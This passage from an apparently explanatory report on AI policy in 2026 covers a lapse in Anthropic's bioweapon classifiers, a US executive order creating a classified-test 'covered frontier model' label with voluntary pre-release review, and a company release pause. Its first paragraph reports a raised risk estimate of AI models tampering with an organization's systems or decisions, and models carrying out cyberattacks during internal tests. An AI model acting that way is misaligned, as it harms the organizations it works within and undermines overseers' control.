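Protection can also lapse without any change to ratings or rules. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The same report raised its estimate of the risk of models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model,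 raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) gives recent security incidents as the reason, including cyberattacks that three of the company's models had carried out during internal tests.

### What the US government may do before a release

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a government label for AI models, "covered frontier model". It directed several agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to set the level at which a model qualifies for the label. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

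The rest is voluntary for developers. A company may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. It may also give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

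The order gives nobody the power to clear or block a model. It expressly rules out using this part to require licensing or approval before release. If officials examine a model for 30 days and raise no objection, the company can release it, but it could have done so without asking them. The order doesn't explain how a model loses the label. Since the tests are classified, outsiders can't check whether a model deserves the label, and developers see the results only as officials think appropriate.

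The label may still have practical effects. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the scheme voluntary in form but described the tests and the review period as significant new machinery. A company that hopes to sell to the government has a reason to cooperate. The order also leaves other legal powers intact, and the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order was signed.

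The strictest restriction of the autumn came from Anthropic. Its chief executive announced in a November 30 essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The June order does not authorize officials to require that pause or to decide when it should end.
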